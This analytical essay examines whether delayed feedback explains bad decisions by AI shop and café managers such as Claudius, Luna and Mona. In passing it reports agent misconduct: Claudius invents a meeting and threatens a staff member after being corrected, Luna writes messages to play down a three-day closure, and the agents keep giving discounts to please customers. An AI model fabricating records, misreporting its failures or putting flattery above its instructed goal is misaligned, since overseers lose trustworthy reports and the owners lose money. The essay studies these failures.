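| Instruction to reason step by step | 98 | 94 | 36 | 92 | 97 | 35 |
| Earlier moves and their effects | 96 | 64 | 22 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| Reward after each move | 93 | 63 | 18 | 63 | 89 | 0 |
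| Running total of rewards | 95 | 79 | 30 | 61 | 99 | 10 |
| Model's summary of its own strategy | 33 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 69 | 20 |

Random moves succeeded in 44% of attempts on the smallest grid, 11% on the largest and 6% on the grid with a wall. Llama with all the information therefore did worse than chance on every grid. A conventional reinforcement learning program, which had practised on each grid, succeeded every time.

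The effects varied by type of feedback, although the paper's title attributes the declines to feedback in general. The largest declines came after adding the record of earlier moves and the model's summary of its own strategy. Adding the reward changed Llama's success rate by at most four points, which could easily be chance, and helped Qwen on two grids. Then adding the running total raised success in five of six cases. But when the researchers added the total directly to the basic prompt, success fell in five of six cases, mostly by a few points.

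The rewards may also have contained very little information. Under the standard scoring for this grid world, the reward is zero after every move until the agent reaches the goal, and the average rewards in the experiment fit that pattern. If the experiment used this scoring, the model received the same zero whether it moved to within one step of the goal or walked into a wall. A shop's daily sales report is noisy, but it provides more useful feedback.

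These models are also much smaller than the ones that run shops, and newer models seem to make better use of their own history. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, tested GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 155 web tasks and 134 simulated household tasks, with five attempts at each. Adding a history of past interactions to the prompt raised success by 10 to 19 percentage points in three of the four combinations of model and task set, and lowered it by less than one point in the fourth. The decline in the grid world therefore doesn't reliably predict how a current agent would use a sales ledger, though a badly written summary could still mislead a stronger model.

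### Turning results into rules

Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to know when an agent should trust a lesson. Suppose an agent on a shopping website picks the wrong product because it overlooked a size requirement. The lesson "Check every requirement before choosing" would help with its next step. But one failure is weak evidence for a permanent rule, and an agent that saves every such lesson will soon be following some bad ones.

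Their system, StepLearn, separates these two uses. When something informative happens, such as an error message or several steps without progress, a smaller model writes a rule stating when it applies, what to do and what effect to expect. The agent can use the rule immediately, but only for the rest of that attempt. Before making the rule available in later attempts, the system tests it without showing it to the agent. Whenever the agent happens to take an action that the rule covers, the system records the predicted effect beforehand and then compares it with what happened.

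The comparison can support the rule, contradict it or be inconclusive. A missing result or a reward of zero halfway through a task does not count as a failure, and a result at the end of the attempt can still support or contradict the rule. The attempt that produced the rule doesn't count, and each later attempt counts only once. The rule becomes permanent after enough successes, if they make up a large enough share of the clear results. If the system required three successes and a 75% success rate, three successes and one failure would be enough, but three successes and two failures would not.

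When GPT-5 mini carried nothing over between attempts, its success rate was 46.5% on web tasks and 21.6% on household tasks. StepLearn raised these rates to 59.9% and 84.0%. EvoTest, the best competing method, changes the agent's set-up only after a complete attempt, and it reached 55.6% and 71.3%. The two methods differ in more than timing, so the gap between them does not measure the value of quicker feedback alone.

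With the same weights and the same household tasks, GPT-5 mini succeeded almost four times as often when the scaffold saved and checked its lessons. A poor result from an agent without such a scaffold is therefore weak evidence of what the model could learn. However, the agents could try each task five times, which running a shop doesn't allow.

StepLearn would also have trouble with noisy results. In the earlier price test, comparing a single day at each price favoured the wrong price 28% of the time. If StepLearn tested the correct rule with one such pair of days at a time, about 72% of the results would support it. The threshold is 75%, so with enough tests StepLearn would probably reject the rule. It would do better with rules whose effects are immediately obvious, such as "ask the supplier for a discount before paying".

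### Learning how long to wait

An agent may also judge a decision before its result is due. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn how long an action takes. The agents used a simulated version of Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many computers. They started one of three jobs, which took 35, 45 or 55 seconds on average, then chose how long to wait before checking whether it had finished. Each check returned only "pending" or "done". Before the next job, the agent received a summary of the number of checks and total time for the previous one.

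The researchers scored each attempt by multiplying the number of checks by a penalty for finishing late:

score = checks × exp(delay in noticing ÷ true duration)

A lower score is better. If a job takes 40 seconds and the agent checks once, after 60 seconds, the score is exp(20 ÷ 40), or about 1.65. An agent that checks after 30 seconds and again after 44 finds out sooner that the job is done, but it scores 2 × exp(4 ÷ 40), or about 2.21, because it checked twice.

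Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long waits and shortened them over 12 rounds. GPT-5.1 made good estimates from the beginning. Qwen3-Next always waited 60 seconds, which scored fairly well only because the jobs rarely took longer. Part of the improvement came from the prompt, which told the models to begin with a cautious wait and gradually reduce it. The experiment still shows that some models can adjust their waiting times after a few clear results, without any change to their weights.

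This skill would be useful in a shop, where an agent that knows refunds take three weeks could wait that long before judging a new supplier. But each Kubernetes result came from one known action and arrived within about a minute, so the experiment did not test credit assignment.

### Separating late results from poor judgment

None of these experiments changes only how soon or how often results arrive while keeping the model and business task the same. Long and colleagues came closest when they showed every agent the current customer demand. The factory normally learns about demand through a chain of orders, each of which takes a week to arrive and reflects another agent's mistakes. Sharing the true figure cut costs by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model. But it removed the delay and the distortion together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The agents also received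 the figure before they ordered, so it was better information for their next decision rather than feedback on an earlier one.

The spending limit worked about as well for GPT-4o mini and better for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, although it gave the agents no feedback on their results. It only stopped them from overreacting with huge orders. In the 25-week games, the researchers set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which a real business would not know in advance. Small changes in wording also mattered. Asking the agents to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised the small Qwen model's by 70%. An experiment on feedback would therefore have to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

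A pricing task would suit such a test better than the beer game, where an agent can calculate its costs from its stock and backlog even if nobody reports them. Researchers could give the same model the same customers and starting information in two versions of the task, then deliver sales reports after one day in one version and after thirty days in the other. If late feedback is the problem, the agent with quick reports should improve sooner.

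Even that test would leave out how customers in a real shop try to influence the agent. In the beer game, nobody asks the agent for a discount or tells it a sad story, and a grid world has no customers. These experiments can show how models handle delay and use their own records, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an agent gives away its profit to please customers.

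## Case reports: Project Vend's first phase and Andon Market, decision by decision

Customers put a lot of pressure on the agent that ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They asked for discounts, ordered blocks of metal for fun and, according to Anthropic, tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Nobody ran a second shop with faster or clearer results, so this was not an experiment on feedback. But a detailed case report can still rule out some explanations by showing what the agent knew when it made a decision and what it found out afterwards.

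### A month in the office shop

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payments. According to its prompt, the agent owned a vending machine and should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff at Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free.

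The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It ordered stock by email, but the emails went only to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler.

The agent did some things well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. When an employee suggested taking orders in advance, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It also turned down orders for sensitive items. The shop's net worth still fell over the month. Anthropic traces the steepest drop to the agent buying a large batch of metal cubes, which it priced below what it had paid.

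### Four mistakes

The table sets out four of the agent's decisions by what it could have known in advance and what it could have learned later.

| Decision | What the agent could have known | When a consequence would show | What happened after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru | The offer and, after a web search, the $15 price | Never | No objection reported |
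| Pricing metal cubes without research | The cost, from a web search or a supplier's quote | When the supplier's bill came, if the agent compared it with the price | No specific objection reported |
| Selling Coke Zero for $3.00 near a free supply | Only what people in the office told it | Over days, as slow sales | The agent changed nothing |
| Giving Anthropic staff 25% off | That nearly all its customers were staff | A smaller payment at every sale | The agent announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days |

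The agent could have worked out the profit on the Irn-Bru order by subtraction. Its refusal looks odder because it had tracked down Dutch chocolate milk and sold metal cubes, so it had no general objection to unusual requests. Its reply that it would remember the request for "future inventory decisions" suggests that it mistook an offer to buy for a suggestion about what to stock. Sales reports would not correct that misunderstanding. The customer may have been joking, since many of the staff were testing the agent, but the agent could have asked for the $100 in advance and lost nothing.

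The metal cubes also began as a joke. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes would cost. This mistake did produce a result, since anyone who compared the bill with the quoted price could see the loss. However, the agent's tools did not always show it what it had paid for its stock.

Delayed feedback could have made the loss larger, but Anthropic does not give the order of events. If the agent promised cubes to a dozen people before the first bill came, it committed to a dozen bad sales without any feedback. If it kept quoting low prices after seeing a bill, it ignored clear feedback. In either case, the first quote was a mistake that a web search would have prevented.

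The Coke Zero case is different because the agent could not see the office, so it couldn't know that the staff fridge held the same drink for free until someone mentioned it. Slow sales would have been a weak clue, since they could also mean that people disliked the drink or the price. A customer then told the agent exactly what was wrong, which was far more useful than a week of sales figures, but the agent carried on as before. This is only weak evidence against the feedback explanation, because the Coke may have sold anyway, perhaps to people willing to pay $3 when the free fridge was empty.

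The feedback explanation fits a less obvious failing better. The agent raised a price because of high demand only once in the month, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. A product that sells out because its price is too low looks like a success in the accounts. Even so, the agent had a hint that demand was high, because it noticed when stock ran low and reordered.

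The staff discount was a 25% price cut for almost everyone. Suppose a can costs the shop $1.50 and normally sells for $2.50. The discount lowers the price to about $1.88 and the profit from $1.00 to about 38 cents, so the shop has to sell about 2.7 times as many cans to earn the same profit. If the normal price is less than a third above cost, every discounted sale loses money. Only a trial could show how many more cans people would buy at the lower price, but a shopkeeper who had done this calculation would want a good reason to expect sales to nearly triple before offering the discount.

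An employee questioned the discount, pointing out that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The agent answered "You make an excellent point!" and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and drop the discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

### Being told about a mistake and paying for it

The employee's objection was an argument, not an outcome signal, because it didn't report how any sale had turned out. People often ignore good advice until the mistake costs them money, so a supporter of the feedback explanation could say that the agent had heard the argument but had not yet lost money by ignoring it.

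When a person loses money, the loss is informative and also painful, and the pain helps the lesson stick. Claudius could get only the information, which would arrive as text whether it came from a $20 loss or the employee's objection. The objection was more useful because the employee raised it while the discount was still running, identified the decision and explained what was wrong with it. A falling balance would have left Claudius to work out which of its many decisions was to blame. Claudius dropped the employee's lesson within days, so it probably would not have kept one from a faster sales report. It might have trusted its own accounts more than one customer's remark, but nobody tested that.

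The shop also had a quick but misleading source of feedback in its customers' reactions. Employees talked the agent into discount codes over Slack, then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. A customer can thank the agent for a discount within seconds, while the lost profit is spread over a month of accounts. If the agent treated customers' reactions as a measure of how the business was doing, it was following a proxy that rewarded it for losing money. This version of the feedback explanation also depends on the model explanation, because the agent was instructed to make a profit and its prompt didn't mention pleasing anyone.

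Lost memory would also explain why the discounts returned. The agent relied on its notes to remember its plan to end them, so if it never wrote the plan down or didn't look it up, it had no such plan when the next employee asked for a discount. Someone with the logs could check whether the plan was in the context window when the agent issued the first new discount code. If it was, lost memory was not the cause, and eagerness to please becomes the most likely explanation.

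The notes themselves could be wrong. On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal only after its notes recorded an invented meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that this was all an April Fool's joke. A quick correction from someone who knew the facts had made matters worse for a while, and an event that never happened had entered the records the agent was supposed to learn from. The agent also told customers for a time to send payments to an account that did not exist.

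Anthropic thinks many of the mistakes very likely came from an inadequate scaffold, and it names learning and memory as "substantial challenges". It suggests more careful prompts, easier-to-use tools, better search and a customer database. It tentatively blames the eagerness to please on helpfulness training, and proposes stronger prompts and regular reflection on the shop's results to counter it. In the longer run, developers could train models with rewards for sound business decisions.

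Only some of these remedies concern feedback. Regular reflection would make the agent review results it already had, and training on business decisions fits the view that models have practised on the wrong things. A customer database or a better search tool mainly supplies facts before a decision. Andon Labs had given the agent more advanced tools by the time Anthropic published its diagnosis, and Anthropic says they made it more reliable. Anthropic reports no results for the other remedies, so those are informed guesses, and fairly hopeful ones about its own product, since a developer can change a prompt or a tool much faster than a model's habits. The second phase of the project tried several of them.

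### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs then gave a newer model a real shop, with outside suppliers and the public as customers. Andon Market sells gifts, books and candles in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. It opened on 10 April 2026 according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, though Pirate Wires gives the date as 1 April. The agent in charge, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in all. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit.

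*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It used email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, describes the agent ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing the staff rota without human approval. But Andon Labs still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. The founders could therefore have stopped an expensive mistake, and the mistakes that reached the shop floor may be the ones that looked too small to stop.

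The same post says that the agent faces "real consequences", unlike in a simulation. The consequences are real for Andon Labs, which signed the lease, but Luna, like Claudius, receives them as figures and messages.

Visitors in April found a strange selection. The New York Times reporter saw four copies of a book about mushrooms, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and many candles. Some of the T-shirts and mugs had a smiley face misprinted as a plain circle. Luna had also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale.

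The seat cover mistake had nothing to do with late results. Luna lost track of what the covers were for between ordering and listing them, and the founders complained about its memory. The candles are harder to judge, because only sales can show whether shoppers on Union Street want them, and two weeks of trade in a quiet shop provide little evidence. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy a few of each kind and wait, but it does not explain why Luna kept ordering more.

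Early sales may also have misled Luna. It acknowledged in its post that some customers come because they are curious about the AI, and that this will not sustain a three-year lease. A tourist buying a branded mug is weak evidence of what the neighbours will want in a year. In Hogarth's terms this is a wicked environment, because the customers Luna learns from in the first months differ from those it will later depend on. The feedback explanation has merit here, although nobody has shown that misleading early sales led Luna to make a particular bad purchase.

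The shop also closed for three days because Luna had scheduled nobody to work. ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* reports the mistake and quotes Backlund saying that Luna then wrote messages to play it down. Luna could have spotted the gap by reading its own rota, and the result was obvious on the first morning. Three days of rent come to about $750, on top of the lost sales.

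### Rent, wages and bad decisions

The New York Times reported that the shop had lost $13,000 by late April. Alex Heath, who visited the shop that month, wrote in *What happens when AI runs a store*, a piece in the newsletter Sources, that Luna had *spent* about $13,000. These claims differ because money spent on candles that are still on the shelf is not yet lost.

Rent and wages would have accounted for much of the $13,000 whoever was in charge. Half a month's rent is $3,750. Andon Market's website lists opening hours that add up to 56 a week, and Luna paid one employee $24 an hour and two others $22. At the lower rate, having one person in the shop for two weeks costs about $2,460, so rent and wages together come to about $6,200. With two people in the shop, they come to nearly $8,700, or two thirds of the $13,000.

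The latest balance comes from LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary that refers to TIME magazine's reporting. The shop started with $100,000 in March and had $61,186 left five months later, a fall of $38,814. Five months' rent is $37,500, nearly the whole fall. Employing one person behind the counter for the 18 weeks from opening to mid-August adds about $22,000, before any spending on stock or decoration. Either the account paid both rent and wages, in which case the shop must have earned about $21,000 from sales after paying for the goods, or Andon Labs covered some of the costs elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so it may well handle the wages separately. Because the shop could have reached this balance with reasonable sales or with hardly any, the figure is very weak evidence about Luna's judgment.

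A rough calculation shows how hard it was for the shop to make a profit. Rent and one person's wages come to about $12,800 a month. If the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it needs sales of about $25,700 a month to break even. That is $845 a day, or 30 of its $28 mugs. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, from the shop's first two weeks, Luna forecasts that it can turn a profit in three months, and the founders call that unlikely. Stan reports that by mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit. Luna had access to the rent, wages and daily sales, so it could have checked its forecast against a break-even estimate like this one without waiting three months.

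The founders set the rent when they signed the lease, and Luna's decisions did not affect it. Wages are partly Luna's responsibility, because it set the hours and the rota. Opening for an extra hour with one person costs $22, so at the same margin it has to bring in $44 of sales to break even. A second person on the shift has to bring in another $44 an hour. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* reports few customers and two employees who did not seem to be doing anything. One visit proves little, and the guarantee on pay may mean that shorter hours would save nothing. But if Luna regularly put two people in an empty shop, that would have cost about $1,200 a week, far more than the seat covers.

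The founders' decisions also caused some of the lost sales. They left out price tags so that customers would have to telephone Luna to ask for prices, and they made customers call Luna to pay even though the checkout didn't require it. An employee told Heath that customers' most consistent behavior was haggling with Luna for discounts. A shop that aimed only at profit would not invite haggling on every sale.

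The mistakes that made the news therefore account for a small part of the money lost. The shop may have lost more by not stocking goods that would have sold better, but that can't be measured from one shop. A person paying the same rent might also have lost money for five months.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna's handling of one employee tests the feedback explanation better than the accounts do, because the results came quickly and often. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising an article in The Decoder, Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring this person. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the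 other 11 pass.

Each late arrival gave Luna clear, same-day feedback on a decision it had made and could change. Yet Luna did not apply its own rule even after seventeen of them. Stan describes warnings and extra training over several months, but no action on the contract. Andon Labs then stepped in, asked Luna to search its memory for its rules, and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

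The change came right after the reminder, before Luna could have learned from any new results of its decisions. That timing fits lost memory much better than poor feedback. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs attributes the episode to a common weakness of current agents, which follow direct instructions but struggle to retain knowledge over long periods and to act without being asked.

However, the reminder was not neutral. A language model, like a human manager, can guess what answer its bosses expect when they ask whether an employee is still a good fit. Luna tends to go along with whoever is talking to it, which may explain both its earlier leniency and the dismissal. LobsterBlog attributes the leniency to training and says that Luna answered "no worries" to all 27 late arrivals among the staff. To test whether the handbook or the question led to the dismissal, Andon Labs could have shown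 Luna the handbook again without asking anything.

Leniency can also make business sense. Finding and training a replacement costs money, and a quiet shop may lose few sales when an employee is late. But Petersson thought a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. Another employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest they had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity".

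### What a single shop can prove

Late or missing results cannot explain all of the agents' bad business decisions. With the metal cubes, the agent could have looked up the cost before it named a price. The discounts and the late arrivals show that prompt, clear information does not reliably change what an agent does. Better feedback might still have prevented some of the losses.

These cases also don't show how often agents go wrong. Luna's post mentions dozens of decisions a day. Two dozen a day would come to about 3,000 by mid-August, and the press has described perhaps ten of them. Reporters choose the funny ones, and the companies have their own reasons for publishing. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, argues that the shop has no clear purpose except marketing for Andon Labs. A story about 1,000 toilet seat covers gets more attention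 than a correct order of greeting cards, so the published cases probably make the agents look more erratic than they were.

Anthropic compared Claudius with what it would expect of a human manager, but no human ran the shop under the same conditions, including customers who tried to talk down every price. Even comparisons over time within one shop are risky, because the model may have changed. TechFeed says Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in August, while Stan says Sonnet 4.6. If Andon Labs did switch models, one may have tolerated the late arrivals and another may have recommended the dismissal.

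Researchers can test an agent's decisions in a way they can't test a human shopkeeper's. If they have kept the exact text the agent was given before a decision, they can rerun that decision a hundred times and change one thing. They could give Claudius the next discount request with its own plan to end discounts included, then without the plan, then with a line showing what the last ten discounts had cost. If only the line about costs stopped the discounts, that would be the first good evidence from the office shop for the feedback explanation.

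## Before-and-after comparisons: new tools, new targets and new models

A cruder test is to change something in a running business and see whether the business does better. Anthropic and Andon Labs did this with the office shop in 2025, and Andon Labs did it with a café in Stockholm in 2026. Such a comparison is convincing only if little else changed at the same time, but much else changed in both businesses.

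### New tools for the office shop

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on the second phase of Project Vend. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had new instructions, better tools and two other agents to work with. Clothius designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive and set targets for Claudius, such as selling 100 items in a week.

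If poor feedback during the run had caused the earlier losses, faster or clearer results should have helped most. But most of the changes in the table gave the agent something else.

| Change | What it gave the agent | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory system that always shows purchase costs | The cost of an item before setting its price | Earlier information |
| Web browser | Prices and delivery times from suppliers' websites | Earlier information |
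| Customer database | Records of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Mostly earlier information, with some feedback on past orders |
| Required checks before each quote | Fixed steps for handling a request for a new product | Fixed procedure |
| Payment links | A way to collect the money before ordering the goods | Fixed procedure, if the agent always uses them |
| Feedback forms | Customers' opinions | Faster feedback |
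| Targets from Seymour Cash | Regular comparisons of results with a goal | Faster feedback |

The shop did much better. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, even though it had added a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions were to research both before replying. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

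An agent required to look up the cost of a metal cube can quote a profitable price for the first one it sells, so this gain may not have come from learning from results. Anthropic has not published the individual quotes that would show how quickly prices improved.

The success of the checks fits several of the other explanations. The checks supply a missing fact, which would help if poor tools were the problem. They work even if the agent has forgotten every earlier sale. They may help an agent that is too eager to please, because it can see a supplier's price when the customer asks for a bargain.

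Results contributed to the recovery, but mainly because people acted on them. Staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs saw the first phase lose money, worked out some of the reasons and changed the prompt and tools. Anthropic compares procedures to an "institutional memory" that helps employees avoid common mistakes. The business as a whole learned from a month of late and messy results, which the agent had failed to do alone.

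### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Seymour Cash, Claudius's manager, was the closest thing in the project to a test of faster feedback. Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel, and it replied with figures and instructions. In one message, it congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, which it gave as 208% of the target. It also set a goal of $15,000 for the quarter and said the shop had made $2,649.20 so far, with $12,287.25 to go. The correct remainder is $12,350.80. The $64 error would not ruin the shop, but it was a basic arithmetic mistake by a manager whose job was to check the numbers.

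Revenue is a proxy target that can reward selling below cost. Cash's message partly dealt with this by ruling out prices with a margin under 50%, but that rule applies to the price at the time of sale and doesn't cover money the shop gives back later. Another of Cash's possible targets, to make no transactions at a loss, could also miss refunds. If a customer pays full price and then gets a full refund, the original sale can still look profitable, depending on how the shop keeps its books.

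After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2 in revenue, while a refund costs it the full $10, plus the item if the customer keeps it.

Whether the shop gained overall depends on how common refunds and credits were at the start. The table below applies Anthropic's percentages to two versions of an invented shop. In both, every item sells for $10, a discount takes off $2, and the shop originally gives 100 discounts and 20 free items a month. One version starts with five refunds and five $10 credits a month, and the other starts with ten of each.

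| Revenue given up per month | Five refunds and credits, before | Five refunds and credits, after | Ten refunds and credits, before | Ten refunds and credits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $200 | $40 | $200 | $40 |
| Free items | $200 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Refunds | $50 | $150 | $100 | $300 |
| Store credits | $50 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Total | $500 | $390 | $600 | $640 |

The first shop gives up 22% less revenue than before, and the second gives up 7% more. A manager who tracked only discounts would see the same 80% improvement in both. Anthropic reports the changes but not the underlying numbers, so its shop could resemble either one.

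The proxy target seems to have shifted the loss to where nobody was measuring it, but there are more ordinary explanations. A business with more machines and more sales will have more refunds even if its policy stays the same. Customers who couldn't get a discount in advance may also have started asking for refunds afterwards.

Cash was also not very strict. It turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots. On some nights the two agents messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic later stopped this with firmer prompts. The company concludes that the shop may have started making money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

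This is weak evidence against the feedback explanation. Claudius received frequent reports, but they contained mistakes and came from a manager that praised revenue and usually said yes. A manager that subtracted refunds and credits from revenue before giving praise might have helped more.

### Newer models and bored customers

The shop's recovery has too many possible causes to attribute it to any one of them. The model changed twice, and a newer model might have made better decisions with the old tools. Anthropic adjusted the set-up throughout and says there was no clean break between the phases. It also credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts. The staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so even the original agent might have given fewer by then.

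Some of the profit came from selling different things. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself, so the improvement came more from new equipment than from better judgment.

To separate the effect of the new model from that of the new tools, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones. It did let Wall Street Journal reporters try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters found creative ways to get free goods, but they were trying to break the shop, so their results are weak evidence of how it would do with ordinary customers.

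The newer agents still made mistakes that better records would not have prevented. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier. If the January price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was below, the engineer would pay the shop.

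Cash had chosen $0.65 as the midpoint of a supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. Within that range, the shop could gain or lose up to $60, and it charged nothing for taking that risk. The deal was also illegal, because a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Cash cancelled it when another employee pointed this out.

Delayed feedback did not cause the mistake in the onion deal. The result would have arrived months later, but both agents had the terms from the beginning, and a calculation or a search could have revealed the problems. Claudius also tried to hire an employee to guard the fridge for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Cases like these favour the model explanation, although the shop's higher profits show that an agent with these weaknesses can still run a better business when its tools and procedures improve.

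### Too many tomatoes in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). The agent in charge, nicknamed Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It managed the baristas through Slack, and customers could talk to it. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona was instructed to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and try to work out the details for itself.

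Mona was good at some of the work. It arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and hired baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes two promising deals from the first two weeks. A customer who wanted to give away coffee paid in advance for 300 free-drink codes, at a total of $952, or $3.17 each. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Unlike Claudius with the Irn-Bru, Mona recognised an unusual offer as a chance to earn money.

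Its purchasing was much worse. In about two months, Gemini spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000 in sales. Some of that spending may have gone to equipment and opening stock, since Qahwa World attributes most of the café's early costs to setting up. But the agent also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees.

Bread is a better test of the feedback explanation than gloves because the results come in every day. A café that orders too much has loaves left over in the evening, and one that orders too late has no sandwiches. Mona made both mistakes. In the first two weeks, it missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It kept missing the deadline even though the cause was obvious and the consequence came quickly. That counts against the first version of the feedback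 explanation, unless the agent had lost track of the earlier missed deadlines.

Mona did respond to another clear result, but badly. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling before the baristas could use them, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026, quoting Andon Labs). It had identified the problem correctly but chosen an unsuitable remedy, and more feedback about spoilage would only have confirmed what it already knew.

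It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

### Were the old orders forgotten?

Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames the repeated orders of items such as napkins on the agent's limited context window. She told the Associated Press that once an old order is no longer in the window, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

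This explanation fits one incident very well. Mona placed ten orders with a supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, and the delivery fees alone came to $106. An agent that can't see its previous order behaves like the shopkeeper in the beer game who ignores the beer he has already ordered. An easy test would be to automatically include a list of recent orders in every prompt. If forgetting is the whole problem, the duplicate orders should then stop.

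But they might not stop. In the experiments by Long and colleagues, language models failed to account correctly for goods on order even when the prompt told them how much was coming, so an agent can have a fact in its context window and still not use it. Andon Labs could check its logs to see whether the first nine orders were still visible when Mona placed the tenth.

Several of the other mistakes have little to do with forgetting old orders. The egg order came in the first week of stocking up, and even a perfect record of past purchases would not have shown that the café had no stove. Forgetting also does not explain why the agent chose canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. If Mona bought the 3,000 gloves in six batches of 500, forgetting is a likely cause, but if it bought them all at once, it misjudged how many a small café needs.

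Lost memory therefore probably explains some of the waste. It may also have kept Mona from connecting a crowded storeroom with the orders that filled it, even if the staff reported the problem clearly.

### A more careful manager

By June 2026, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as Mona's model. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit that month and interviews the barista Kajetan Grzelczak, who had worked under both models. Grzelczak remembered the earlier Mona as flexible and relaxed about suggestions. The new one checked the stock down to the box. Staff got questions about why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. When Grzelczak requested a sandwich fridge, Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead.

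The café had earlier bought things nobody needed, but by the day of the visit it was running short of what customers wanted. There were no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was missing too.

The feedback from the business was much the same before and after the switch, with baristas still reporting problems and sales still coming in each day. Behaviour changed a lot even though the feedback was similar, which supports the model explanation, because the two models seem to have handled the same job differently. This does not show that GPT-5.5 had better judgment, since an empty menu also loses money.

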